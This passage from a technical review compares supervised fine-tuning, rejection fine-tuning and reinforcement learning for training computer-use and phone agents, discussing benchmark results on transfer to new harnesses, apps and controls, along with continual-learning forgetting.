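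The two methods differed in more than how they treated failures. The GRPO run discarded tasks on which all attempts earned the same reward and kept sampling until it had enough tasks with differing rewards, whereas rejection fine-tuning had no such filter. GRPO became less stable when the team removed the filter. Some of its advantage may therefore come from choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Lu, Feng and colleagues found that this kind of selection could also improve SFT on images.

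All the web agents in these comparisons used one harness, so their scores say nothing about a change of controls. Peng and colleagues did test that with coding agents, using SFT alone. They collected 12,000 successful trajectories in each of two harnesses and trained a separate model on each set:

| Harness used for SFT | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
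| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The untrained model scored 22.0% in OpenHands, so SFT in the other harness did not improve its score there and may have lowered it slightly. The bugs were the same in both harnesses, which means the model's ability to fix them depended heavily on the commands and message formats in its demonstrations. Peng and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations in several harnesses, which resembles Lin and colleagues' remedy for Sokoban.

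## Four ways of training the same model, tested on eight benchmarks

The two runs that shared an SFT checkpoint had opposite results on different benchmarks, so a comparison needs a wide set of tests. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in four ways: SFT, rejection fine-tuning, reinforcement learning alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They did all the training on synthetic computers, then tested the agents on eight outside benchmarks.

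### Synthetic computers with a history

Each synthetic computer belongs to an invented person, such as Lars Petersen, who installs audio-visual equipment in Minneapolis. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, generated each person's history day by day, adding files, messages, calendar entries and shop orders, so that a task could depend on something that happened a week earlier. There are 36 people and 640 saved states of their computers.

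An agent can work on these computers through three interfaces:

- websites in a browser, using 15 of WebHarbor's copies, such as Amazon and ESPN
- services such as messaging and email, which it calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model
- the command line, for scripts and files

In one task, the user wants to give a climbing partner, Wren, a portable speaker. A successful attempt took 65 tool calls and went roughly like this:

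1. The agent found Wren's thread in the messaging service.
2. It ran a script on an invoice to see which speaker the user had bought before and what it cost ($49.95).
3. It signed in to the Amazon copy and looked for a speaker with a cylindrical body and a black mesh grille. The listings didn't mention these features, so it had to check the product photos.
4. It put a matching speaker in the cart for $42.99, told Wren, and recorded the choice in a file.

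Three scripts compare the computer's state before and after the attempt. They check for the new file, the message, and the right speaker in the cart. The attempt succeeds only if all three checks pass.

GLM-5.2 also wrote the tasks and the scripts. Agents then attempted each task three times with hints and three times without. The team kept a task only if at least one attempt succeeded, and sent it back for revision if all three attempts without hints succeeded. This left 341 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solves only about 60% of those in the validation set.

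### What each version trained on

The team randomly assigned 100 tasks to SFT, 208 to reinforcement fine-tuning and 33 to validation. The validation tasks are new to the model, but they come from the same pool of people and websites as the training tasks.

For SFT, GLM-5.2 attempted each of the 100 tasks four times, and the team kept at most one success per task. Rejection fine-tuning instead used the starting model's own successes, which were probably few, since that model succeeds in only 5.7% of attempts at validation tasks.

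At such a low success rate, most GRPO groups would give no signal, so Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. With $N$ checks, where $v_i$ is 1 if check $i$ passes and $V$ is 1 if they all do, the reward is

$$r = \min\left(1,\; V + \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right)$$

An attempt that ends in a format error, such as a malformed tool call or a turn that reaches 8,192 tokens, gets −1.

Suppose four attempts at the speaker task all fail, but one passes two checks, two pass one check and one passes none. Their rewards are 0.067, 0.033, 0.033 and 0. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The partial credit is tiny next to the reward for success, but this division gives it full effect when every attempt fails. If all four rewards are the same and the agent hasn't mastered the task, the team runs up to eight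 more attempts.

Partial credit seems to have helped. Without it, the average score of the version with SFT and reinforcement fell from 53.4 to 51.2.

### Equal on the training computers, unequal elsewhere

| Version | Validation tasks solved | Net gain on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.7% | – |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 10.3% | 73 tasks |
| SFT | 37.3% | 93 tasks |
| SFT, then reinforcement | 36.0% | 129 tasks |
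| GLM-5.2, the teacher | 37.9% | 207 tasks |

The net gain is the number of tasks an agent newly solved minus the number it newly failed. It covers seven of the eight benchmarks, which have about 1,300 tasks in total. Wang and colleagues don't report it for reinforcement alone.

After SFT, the model already matched its teacher on the validation tasks. Reinforcement did not improve that score (it fell 1.3 points, about three attempts out of 264), but it helped the model solve 36 more tasks on the outside benchmarks. A team that looked only at validation scores would have seen no benefit from the reinforcement stage.

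The 36-task margin isn't large. If the two agents got different results on a fifth of the tasks, chance in testing alone would typically move the difference by about 16 tasks, and each agent was trained only once.

Rejection fine-tuning transferred surprisingly well. It raised the validation score on the synthetic tasks by less than 5 points, compared with almost 32 for SFT, but its net gain on other benchmarks was nearly four fifths of SFT's. So the model probably didn't need to get much better at the synthetic tasks to improve elsewhere. It may mostly have learned to work more reliably in its harness, which was the same in training and in every test.

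For reinforcement alone, the paper gives scores on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting model | Reinforcement alone | SFT, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 69.6 | 66.3 | 80.8 |
| WebArena | 226 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| QwenClawBench | 100 | 57.9 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
| ClawEval | 300 | 38.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| CUA-Gym | 200 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 66.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 99 | 33.2 | 42.8 | 49.2 |
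| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 99 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Average | | 42.8 | 48.1 | 53.4 |

QwenClawBench and ClawEval test everyday assistant work with tools and files, and Agents' Last Exam has long computer tasks. Some scores include partial credit. To save time, the team ran a sample of the tasks from each of WebArena, CUA-Gym and OSWorld-Verified.

Reinforcement fine-tuning alone produced half of the full recipe's average gain. It came close to the full recipe on ClawEval and slightly beat it on CUA-Gym. The warm start helped most on the two web benchmarks and OSWorld 2.0, where it added 8 to 14 points.

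The Online-Mind2Web results need some caution because the starting model and the full recipe were scored on partly different sets of tasks. The team excluded tasks when a website blocked the agent, and the exact percentages for the two agents can't come from the same number of tasks.

There is no eight-benchmark average for SFT alone, so the most important comparison here, SFT alone against reinforcement alone, has to rely on two partial results, which conflict. On CUA-Gym, OSWorld-Verified and WebArena combined, reinforcement alone solved 47.2% of tasks within 120 steps and SFT solved 44.6%, a difference of about 14 tasks out of 525.

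The other result covers all the outside benchmarks, with tasks sorted into quarters by how many frontier models solved them. On the second-easiest quarter, SFT gained about 15 points over the starting model, and reinforcement learning alone gained 6.7. On the next quarter, the gains were about 11 and 8.7. I'd call this a modest overall lead for SFT, which used half as many training tasks but learned from a much stronger model.

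### Who taught the agent to switch interfaces

Wang and colleagues also measured how often an agent switched interfaces from one tool call to the next, for example by reading a message and then running a script.

| Version | Calls that switched interface | Screen tools as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.4% | 16.3% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Reinforcement alone | 15.7% | – |
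| SFT | 24.7% | 4.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| GLM-5.2, the teacher | 26.3% | 13.6% |

They conclude that the model learned from its teacher to switch. The middle column supports this, since only the versions that imitated GLM-5.2 switched more often than the starting model. When the model learned from its own attempts without a teacher, it switched less.

The last column doesn't fit so well. GLM-5.2 used screen tools in 13.6% of its calls, but its students almost stopped using them, so they can't simply have copied the habit. It also means that nearly all the switching happened away from the screen. One call can take part in at most two switches, so screen tools at 1.6% of calls can account for only about 3 of the 25.5 percentage points. (The count may miss some browser work, because the paper describes Playwright, a browser-automation tool, as an MCP tool in one place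 and as access to the graphical interface in another.)

This seriously limits what the results mean for agents that are supposed to read screens. The agents could also use a separate model to describe images in words. The experiment therefore tests planning and tool choice much more than grounding.

An agent could transfer better without switching more. Reinforcement learning alone and rejection fine-tuning both reduced switching and improved results on outside benchmarks.

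Performance may have declined under reinforcement alone because GRPO can reinforce only what an agent tries. *MEMENTO* (2026) reports a similar case with a text agent that had a tool for condensing its history. Without SFT, the agent rarely used the tool well, so reinforcement taught it to avoid the tool. After SFT, the agent used the tool too often, and reinforcement corrected the overuse. Accuracy with both stages was 8.8 points higher than with reinforcement alone and 23.9 points higher than with SFT alone.

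Reinforcement training doesn't always preserve habits learned from a teacher, though. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same reinforcement recipe to three SFT models with different tool-use habits. The models ended up with similar accuracy but very different rates of tool use, and they were less likely to keep habits that didn't help them succeed.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can also change which interface an agent uses most. In Yu and colleagues' *OpenForgeRL* (2026), reinforcement fine-tuning after SFT reduced the share of tool calls that were general shell commands from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the agent made more use of tools built for each service.

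In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine clicks with shell commands and directly rewarded its choice between them. For each practice task, they first used a stronger model to check whether the shell helped, then gave a small bonus when a successful attempt used the shell only where it did. The agent used the shell for 64.0% of its steps with the bonus and 58.9% without it, while accuracy hardly changed.

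The trained agent also wrote PowerShell commands on Windows after practising only on Linux. It scored 36.0% on WindowsAgentArena, completing about six more tasks than the starting model did using the screen alone. The SFT version has no Windows score, so the gain could come from either training stage.

A teacher seems to matter most for behaviour the starting model rarely shows. Once the behaviour appears often enough, reinforcement can increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged, depending on what earns reward.

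### Successes after the fortieth step

Wang and colleagues' step counts help to test the claim in *UI-Mate* that reinforcement adds long-horizon planning. They cover CUA-Gym, OSWorld-Verified and WebArena, and the last row is slightly off because of rounding:

| Version | Solved within 40 steps | Solved between 40 and 120 | Total within 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9% | 9.7% | 44.6% |
| Reinforcement alone | 32.0% | 15.2% | 47.2% |
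| SFT, then reinforcement | 36.8% | 17.0% | 53.7% |

Both versions with reinforcement solved many more tasks late in the attempt. The difference between SFT and the full recipe appears on each benchmark: 7.5 points for SFT against 18.0 for the full recipe on CUA-Gym, 8.1 against 16.2 on OSWorld-Verified, and 12.4 against 16.4 on WebArena. This is good evidence that reinforcement improved something that SFT on 100 demonstrations had not.

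But the team picked these three benchmarks because reinforcement added the most there. On them, the net gain over the starting model was 30 tasks after SFT and 72 after both stages. Subtracting these from the totals leaves net gains of 63 and 57 on the other four benchmarks in the count, where reinforcement made no clear difference. All of the extra transfer from reinforcement therefore came from the three picked benchmarks.

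The agent also may not have become more persistent. SFT left the agent prone to extremely long turns, and about 24% of its attempts included one of 8,000 tokens or more, compared with 7% of the teacher's. The reinforcement reward penalized turns that hit the token limit, and the share fell to 9%. Removing the penalty for format errors lowered the full recipe's scores on WebArena and OSWorld-Verified by 8.4 points each but didn't lower its score on CUA-Gym.

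Some of the late successes may therefore come from repairing a side effect of SFT. To check, one could remove the attempts with very long turns and see whether the difference between 40 and 120 steps remains.

Other teams have found that reinforcement fine-tuning makes attempts shorter. Chen and colleagues' agent took 19.8 steps per task after SFT and 14.0 after reinforcement, while its OSWorld score rose from 46.0% to 53.6%. Microsoft reports that reinforcement in its synthetic worlds taught an agent to reach the goal in fewer steps.

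These results don't conflict with Wang and colleagues', because an agent can get faster at easy tasks and still learn to keep going on hard ones. The training limits also differed. Wang and colleagues allowed 256 turns per attempt and Chen and colleagues allowed 30 steps, so only Wang and colleagues' agent could learn from long successful attempts.

### The hardest tasks

The full recipe gained 8.6 points on the easiest quarter of outside tasks, 19.9 on the second, 12.2 on the third and 0.3 on the hardest. None of the four versions clearly improved on the hardest quarter, which consists mostly of tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. The starting model and the trained versions each solved between four and seven of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 18.

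Wang and colleagues describe the gains as concentrated on tasks the teacher could solve. That is true of the versions trained with a teacher, but the version trained by reinforcement alone, without a teacher, didn't clearly improve on the hardest quarter of tasks either. When even the best model fails nearly every task, we can't learn much from the tasks about which training method is limiting the agent.

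### A smaller model and a test of the demonstrations

The team also trained Qwen3.5-4B. Three outside benchmarks have scores after each stage:

| Version | Online-Mind2Web | QwenClawBench | OSWorld-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.4 | 44.1 | 18.2 | 29.5 |
| After SFT | 38.5 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 35.3 |
| After SFT and reinforcement | 45.7 | 48.4 | 22.5 | 38.8 |

SFT provided more of the total gain than reinforcement fine-tuning did, as it had with the larger model. The exception is OSWorld-Verified, where SFT changed the result by only one task out of 99 and reinforcement fine-tuning added about 5 points.

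The full recipe raised the 4B model's average across the eight benchmarks from 21.8 to 30.0, a gain of 8.2 points, or 38%. The 35B model gained more points (10.6) but less in relative terms (25%). Wang and colleagues say that larger models benefit more, based on the gains in points.

Results from the 4B model also provide evidence on whether checking that a task was really completed helps SFT transfer, which the studies of demonstrations left open. The team normally required the scripts and two AI judges to agree on every attempt at a task. When they dropped this rule, rebuilt the SFT data and trained again, the average on the same three benchmarks was 28.8, slightly below the untrained model's 29.5. Dropping the rule that the checks must fail on an untouched computer gave 31.1. Dropping three other rules had less effect, with averages between 32.6 and 33.7.

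This strengthens the case for verified demonstrations, although each figure comes from a single training run. Scores on individual benchmarks vary a lot. For instance, the best OSWorld-Verified score, 24.1%, came from a version without one of the rules.

A warm start can also make an agent much worse. *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) fine-tuned a 4B agent on demonstrations for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The model got better at predicting the demonstrations, but it solved only two of 177 tasks in one run and one in another, down from 28 before fine-tuning. The researchers then started reinforcement learning from the base model instead.

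### Unequal training and a single harness

The full recipe used 308 tasks and far more computation than SFT, which used 100 tasks. If reinforcement learning ran for all 64 planned updates, with eight tasks each, the agent made at least 2,048 attempts and possibly three times as many, while SFT had at most 100 demonstrations.

The obvious control would be to continue SFT on GLM-5.2's successes on the other 208 tasks. More SFT might well have helped, because the teacher beat the starting model on outside benchmarks by more than twice as much as the SFT version did. Without that control, we can't say how many of the extra 36 tasks came from the reward and how many from more practice.

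"Reinforcement alone" is also a slightly misleading name. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the starting model, says the model went through both pre-training and post-training, and highlights its agentic coding, which means using tools to work through programming tasks. The model had already learned to follow instructions and call tools, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement would do without prior imitation. That earlier training may also help explain why the model switched so readily from the screen to the command line.

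Using a single harness is the biggest problem for a claim about new interfaces. Wang and colleagues collected the demonstrations, trained the agents and ran every test in OpenCode, which was built for coding agents. The untrained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 33.2% on OSWorld-Verified in OpenCode. Its predecessor of the same size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 54.5% before training in the CUA-Gym study and 50.4% in Chen and colleagues' comparison, each time in a harness designed for working from the screen.

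The comparison is rough because the task samples and scoring differ, but the full recipe's 49.2% is no better than the older model's score without any of this training. A good part of the 16-point gain on OSWorld-Verified may come from the model learning to use OpenCode rather than unfamiliar software.

When Chen and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3.5-9B a shell alongside the screen, its OSWorld score fell from 38.8% to 18.4%. SFT then raised the score to 46.0%, a gain of about 28 points over the untrained model with the shell, or about 7 points over the untrained model without it.

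Even the action format affected the scores. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of the model on the same trajectories. The copy with separate tools for clicks and commands scored 38.8%, while the one with a single tool for both scored 46.0%. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) also found that agents with the same capabilities behaved quite differently depending on whether they used MCP tools or commands.

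Testing on a second harness would help more than adding a ninth benchmark, because Peng and colleagues' coding agents lost most of the benefit of SFT when they changed harness. Nobody has yet checked whether reinforcement fine-tuning would have kept more of its benefit.

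## The same task in a different phone app

In the earlier experiments, the tasks usually changed along with the software, so a lower score could reflect harder tasks rather than poor transfer. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* introduces AnyAppBench, a benchmark that keeps the user's goal fixed and changes only the app. This is level 2 on the novelty scale, a different app with the same function. The benchmark tests 13 finished agents, so it can measure how much their performance drops in a new app but provides little evidence about which training method caused the drop.

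### When two tasks count as the same

AnyAppBench has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as messaging, calendars and maps. Forty-eight keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task, and the other 52 are new. The researchers paired each template with the app or apps that AndroidWorld uses for that category and with two to five alternatives. This gave 520 task-app pairs, covering 11 original apps and 41 new ones.

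Tasks in two apps count as the same if they share the goal, the details, the starting state and the condition for success. For example, "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" succeeds in any clock app if an enabled alarm exists for that time at the end, regardless of which buttons the agent pressed or how the app stores its alarms. Each pairing of task and app has its own verifier, because some clock apps save alarms where a script can read them and others only show them on screen.

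The researchers kept a pair only if a person could finish the task with the agent's six basic actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing. This shows that the task is possible in each app, but not that it's equally easy. Each template also has the same step limit in every app, so an agent gets no extra steps in an app that needs more taps.

### Lower scores in new apps

The 11 agents that worked from the instruction alone completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. The drop of 11.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 14 points. (The other two agents combined a frontier model with a separate model for clicking.)

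The average drop across all 13 agents was almost the same for AndroidWorld's tasks (13.3 points) as for the added ones (13.8 points). Practice on AndroidWorld's tasks therefore can't explain most of the drop, though familiarity with its apps still could.

On AndroidWorld's contact tasks, the agents averaged 84.6% in Google Contacts and 9.0% in an alternative called Connect You. But they did slightly better in Amaze File Manager than in Material Files, the original app. The new apps may also be harder on average.

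### How two of the phone agents learned

MAI-UI-8B comes from Alibaba and started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that AnyAppBench also tests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, describe four stages of training:

1. SFT on reading screens and grounding.
2. SFT on phone tasks, using attempts by people, other agents and MAI-UI itself.
3. Reinforcement on grounding, with a reward for any point inside the target's box.
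4. GRPO on live phone tasks of up to 50 steps, in more than 35 apps.

In the last stage, if every attempt at a task failed, the team added successful attempts saved from earlier in training so that GRPO still had a learning signal.

Tencent trained UI-Voyager-4B quite differently. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and ran three rounds of rejection fine-tuning, which raised the model's AndroidWorld score from 37% to 73%. Other sizes of Qwen3-VL helped produce the first round of attempts, and after that the model was trained on its own successful attempts.

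A second stage compared failed and successful attempts at the same task. In one maze task, both attempts reached the same screen at step 12, where the agent pressed "Right" into a wall in the failed attempt and "Down" in the successful one. The team trained the model to press "Down" at that point, using the ordinary SFT loss. This method raised the AndroidWorld score to 81.0%, while GRPO and PPO from the same checkpoint levelled off at about 76%.

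UI-Voyager therefore learned by imitating examples selected by a verifier. It trained on more than 7,000 tasks, but their range was very narrow because they came from AndroidWorld's own templates with different dates, quantities and files filled in.

The other GUI-trained agents, UI-Venus and GUI-Owl, are harder to classify. AnyAppBench describes them only as post-trained for operating interfaces. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites the original UI-Venus report, whose title gives the training method as "RFT", which can mean either reinforcement or rejection fine-tuning.

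### Larger losses, but higher scores

| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps | Added tasks, original apps | Added tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| UI-Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
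| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 33.7% | 24.7% | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |

On AndroidWorld's tasks, UI-Voyager lost 25.3 points in the new apps, MAI-UI lost 13.7, and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.0. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored lowest in the new apps, about 11 points behind both tuned agents.

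The most useful comparison is between MAI-UI and Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from. Training raised the score on AndroidWorld's tasks by 21.8 points in the original apps and 11.1 in the new ones. On the added tasks, it raised the score by 18.4 points in the original apps and 13.0 in the new ones. So between half and about 70% of the gain carried over to the new apps, much more than the fifth that carried over when Shi and colleagues left the test programs out of SFT.

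This may overstate MAI-UI's transfer, because "new" means only that AndroidWorld doesn't use the app. MAI-UI trained in more than 35 apps, including open-source ones, and some of the 41 new apps may be among them. The comparison also measures all four training stages together, so it doesn't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning produced the transfer.

UI-Voyager struggled with new tasks even in the original apps, where its score fell from 53.9% on AndroidWorld's tasks to 23.2% on the added ones. The 13 agents averaged 46.0% and 45.2% on the same two sets, so the added tasks weren't harder in general. In AndroidWorld's messaging app, UI-Voyager completed 94.4% of the familiar kinds of task but only 25.0% of the added ones, which include forwarding a message and deleting a conversation. The 13 agents averaged 80.8% and 62.8% there.

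UI-Voyager apparently learned AndroidWorld's tasks much better than it learned the apps. It failed at level 1, a new task in a known app, which should be the easiest kind of transfer. (Two appendix tables disagree about which templates came from AndroidWorld in four of the ten categories, but messaging isn't one of them.) Some of its knowledge did carry over to new apps, where it scored 28.6% on AndroidWorld's tasks and 19.1% on the added tasks.

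### Why the method can't take the credit or the blame

UI-Voyager learned by imitation and MAI-UI finished with live reinforcement learning, but that may not be why UI-Voyager transferred worse. UI-Voyager was trained only on variations of AndroidWorld's tasks, while MAI-UI was trained much more widely and has twice as many parameters. Lin, Liu and colleagues also trained GRPO and PPO versions of UI-Voyager from the same rejection-fine-tuned checkpoint. Testing those versions in the new apps would be a far better comparison, but they report results for them only on AndroidWorld.

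The other agents show no clear pattern either. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a general model, had the largest drop on AndroidWorld's tasks, 29.0 points, but still has the highest score in the table in new apps. UI-Venus-Navi-72B, which was trained for interfaces, did no better in new apps than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model of the same size. A single agent's drop can also vary a lot between sets of tasks. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, another general model, lost 3.2 points on AndroidWorld's tasks and 18.7 on the added ones.

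These results are observational, so they can show a surprising weakness, such as UI-Voyager's, but not what caused it. The agents differ in size, starting model and practice data as well as training method, and the benchmark's researchers acknowledge that the agents' exposure to the test apps is mostly unknown.

The harness may matter as much as the app. Published AndroidWorld scores are 81.0% for UI-Voyager, 70.7% for MAI-UI-8B and 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On AnyAppBench's versions of those tasks, in the original apps, all three scored 27 or 28 points lower. The tasks and their weighting aren't identical, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the harness. But UI-Voyager had trained with actions such as opening an app by name, which AnyAppBench's six basic actions don't include. Qwen3-VL-8B, the untuned model, lost about as much as the tuned ones, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have made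 the drop larger.

All these phone agents are also a little dated. MAI-UI's successor scores 82.1% on MobileWorld, a harder phone benchmark, according to *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). The largest MAI-UI model scored 41.7% on the same benchmark. AnyAppBench has no results for the successor, so we don't know whether it also does better when the app changes.

### A list of steps didn't close the gap

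An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know which steps the task needs. AnyAppBench tested this by having Gemini-3.1-Pro write short lists of sub-goals from the task instructions alone. It then gave the lists to five agents and compared about 5,200 matched pairs of attempts.

The lists raised success by 3.2 points in messaging, files, maps, contacts and clocks, but lowered it by 3.5 points in to-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars. In the first group, success rose by 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 in the new ones. This widened the gap between them, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

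This suggests that not knowing the general steps isn't the main problem. An agent may know that it must save a contact and mark it as a favourite, but still not find those controls in an unfamiliar app. In a published example, GPT-5.1 did both in Google Contacts. In another contacts app, it entered the name and number but never saved the contact or marked it as a favourite.

Reinforcement had its clearest lead over SFT in clicking, so it would help to know how many failures were bad clicks. Human reviewers labelled 559 failures and attributed 35% to grounding and 27% to planning. But only one reviewer labelled each failure, and the mix differed greatly between the two groups of categories, which had different reviewers. Two AI judges agreed with each other on only about a quarter of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3.1-Pro a separate grounding model raised their scores in new apps by about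 9 points on AndroidWorld's tasks. On the added tasks, it raised GPT-5.1's score by less than a point and lowered Gemini's by about 4.

### Learning from a recording without training

Developers can also help an agent in a new app by including an example in its input, which doesn't change the model's weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICLWorld* with applications they had built themselves, so no model could have trained on them.

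Each task has an unusual rule, such as a particular letter case for a notification. The agent learns the rule from a text description or from a screen recording of someone following it. The team then tests the agent on a new instance in the same application or in a counterpart, which has the same functions but its own layout, navigation and visual style. These are the results for the 37 computer tasks tested both ways:

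| Model | Recording, same app | Recording, counterpart | Text, same app | Text, counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.4% | 81.1% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 73.0% | 67.6% | 70.3% |
| Average of four weaker models | 19.6% | 31.8% | 23.0% | 34.5% |

With a recording, the two strongest agents scored within three points of their original results when the application changed. Opus 5.5 completed one more task and Astra completed one fewer. With a text rule, Opus 5.5 completed three fewer tasks.

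The weaker models did better in the counterpart apps, by about 12 points on average. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that some of these apps are easier to navigate. If so, the strongest agents may have lost points from the change of app and regained them because the new one was easier. The test also used only one of three versions of each rule. Astra solved 75.7% of tasks with that version and 48.6% with each of the others.

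The comparison measures how well a rule transfers more than how well skill with an interface transfers. Without the rule, Astra completed only 5.4% of these tasks because it couldn't know what the user wanted, whereas in AnyAppBench the instruction states the goal. The absolute scores are stronger evidence about new interfaces. Completing more than 70% of tasks in applications that can't have been in training is impressive, even if the applications resemble ordinary shops and messaging services.

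Models can also memorise without training. On 13 easy tasks, the weaker models averaged 84.6% when the test exactly repeated the situation in the recording, but 46.2% on a new instance in the same application. Opus 5.5 fell only from 100% to 92.3%, and Astra from 100% to 84.6%. The weaker models had often copied the recorded actions without learning the rule. Whether a model learns a general rule or a fixed routine from imitation therefore depends partly on the model.

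### Controls that respond in unfamiliar ways

AnyAppBench changes where the controls are, but tapping still works the same way. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes how the controls respond. In one task, the agent drags a shape into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape follows the cursor exactly. In the altered version, the cursor stays in the centre while the view moves, and the shape moves by an unknown multiple of the agent's command. The agent has to make a small move, see what happened and adjust the next one.

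Agents specialised for interfaces did worse than most general models here. On the four tasks with hidden responses, six specialised agents averaged between 0.3% and 1.8%, while the general models ranged from 0.7% to 45.0%. But most of the specialised agents also did worse with ordinary controls. Five of them scored between 7% and 59% on ordinary dragging, compared with 80% to 100% for the general models. The sixth, Qwen-CUA, scored 99.3% on ordinary dragging and 0.7% on the hidden version, but GPT-6 Astra fell almost as far, from 100% to 2.0%. The results therefore don't show that specialising makes an agent less adaptable.

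The study's training experiment says more about SFT and reinforcement. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 24,000 scripted demonstrations covering all six tasks, then ran GRPO separately on each pair:

| Task | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging, ordinary | 0.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| Dragging, hidden response | 0.0% | 41.3% | 92.0% |
| Finding one of ten icons, ordinary | 0.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
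| Finding one of ten icons, hidden response | 0.0% | 40.7% | 75.3% |
| Rotating an image from its inner ring | 0.0% | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| Rotating an image from its outer ring | 0.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

SFT was enough for the ordinary versions, but reinforcement improved adaptation a lot. After reinforcement, the agent was better at sending a larger command when a shape responded weakly, and the correlation between its commands and the ideal compensation rose from 0.61 to 0.80. The card game and street navigation experiments did not include this kind of looking and trying.

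Demonstrations can also teach exploration. The SFT model scored 12.0% on dragging with a hidden response when its demonstrations showed only one move before each click or release, and 41.3% when they showed moving, checking and correcting. The model trained on one-move demonstrations still did more than copy them. Every ordinary icon demonstration went straight to the right icon, but the model made between two and ten moves before clicking in 46 of its 61 successes on the icon task.

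Adding to the prompt can help too. With hidden responses, Astra found the right icon in 28 of 50 episodes, and in 41 when the prompt included an instruction to explore first and a description of the type of control. The same additions raised its successes on dragging from 1 to 11.

The gains from reinforcement still aren't evidence of transfer to a new kind of control. The tests used new shapes, messages or images, but the sensitivities in the dragging and icon tasks came from the same ranges as in training. Each reinforced agent was also tested on the same pair of tasks it had practised. Training an agent on dragging and icons and then testing it on rotation would show whether it had learned to explore unfamiliar controls. The experiment also lacks a comparison agent that continued SFT for as long as reinforcement ran.

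The advantage was much smaller on ordinary grounding. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B to click described elements, and its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 65.4% before training, 65.1% after SFT and 66.7% after reinforcement fine-tuning. The large grounding gains in the early single-action studies came from older and mostly weaker models, which had more room to improve.

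## Learning new interfaces in sequence without losing old ones

In most of the experiments so far, training ended before the agent encountered the new software. Developers can also keep training an agent each time a new program arrives. The agent then needs to learn the new program quickly without losing much of its ability on the old ones. Agents tend to learn faster with SFT but forget less with reinforcement fine-tuning. Forgetting also affects performance on software the agent hasn't encountered yet, because there it relies on the general skills that earlier fine-tuning left intact.

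### Seven groups of phone apps, one after another

*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts recorded phone tasks from AndroidControl into seven groups by type of app, such as shopping, travel and system tools. The groups contain 89 apps and about 6,000 recordings, and no app appears in more than one group. A model trains on one group at a time without going back to earlier data. The test measures how many of the model's steps match the recording on held-out tasks from the same apps.

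In a preliminary comparison using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, SFT learned a new group faster than GRPO but forgot much more of the first one. The main experiment added Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Every version began with SFT on the shopping apps, and these are the 3B model's results:

| Training on the later groups | Accuracy on each new group, just after training on it | Average loss on earlier groups by the end | Final accuracy, all groups |
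|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.8% | 6.4 points | 76.9% |
| SFT with 5% old data | – | 3.1 points | 79.8% |
| SFT with a penalty for drifting | – | 1.0 point | 80.8% |
| GRPO | 82.5% | 0.7 points | 81.5% |
| SFT on all groups at once | – | – | 83.5% |
| GRPO on all groups at once | – | – | 82.4% |

(The paper gives SFT's average loss as 5.7 points, but its scores for individual groups work out at 6.4.)

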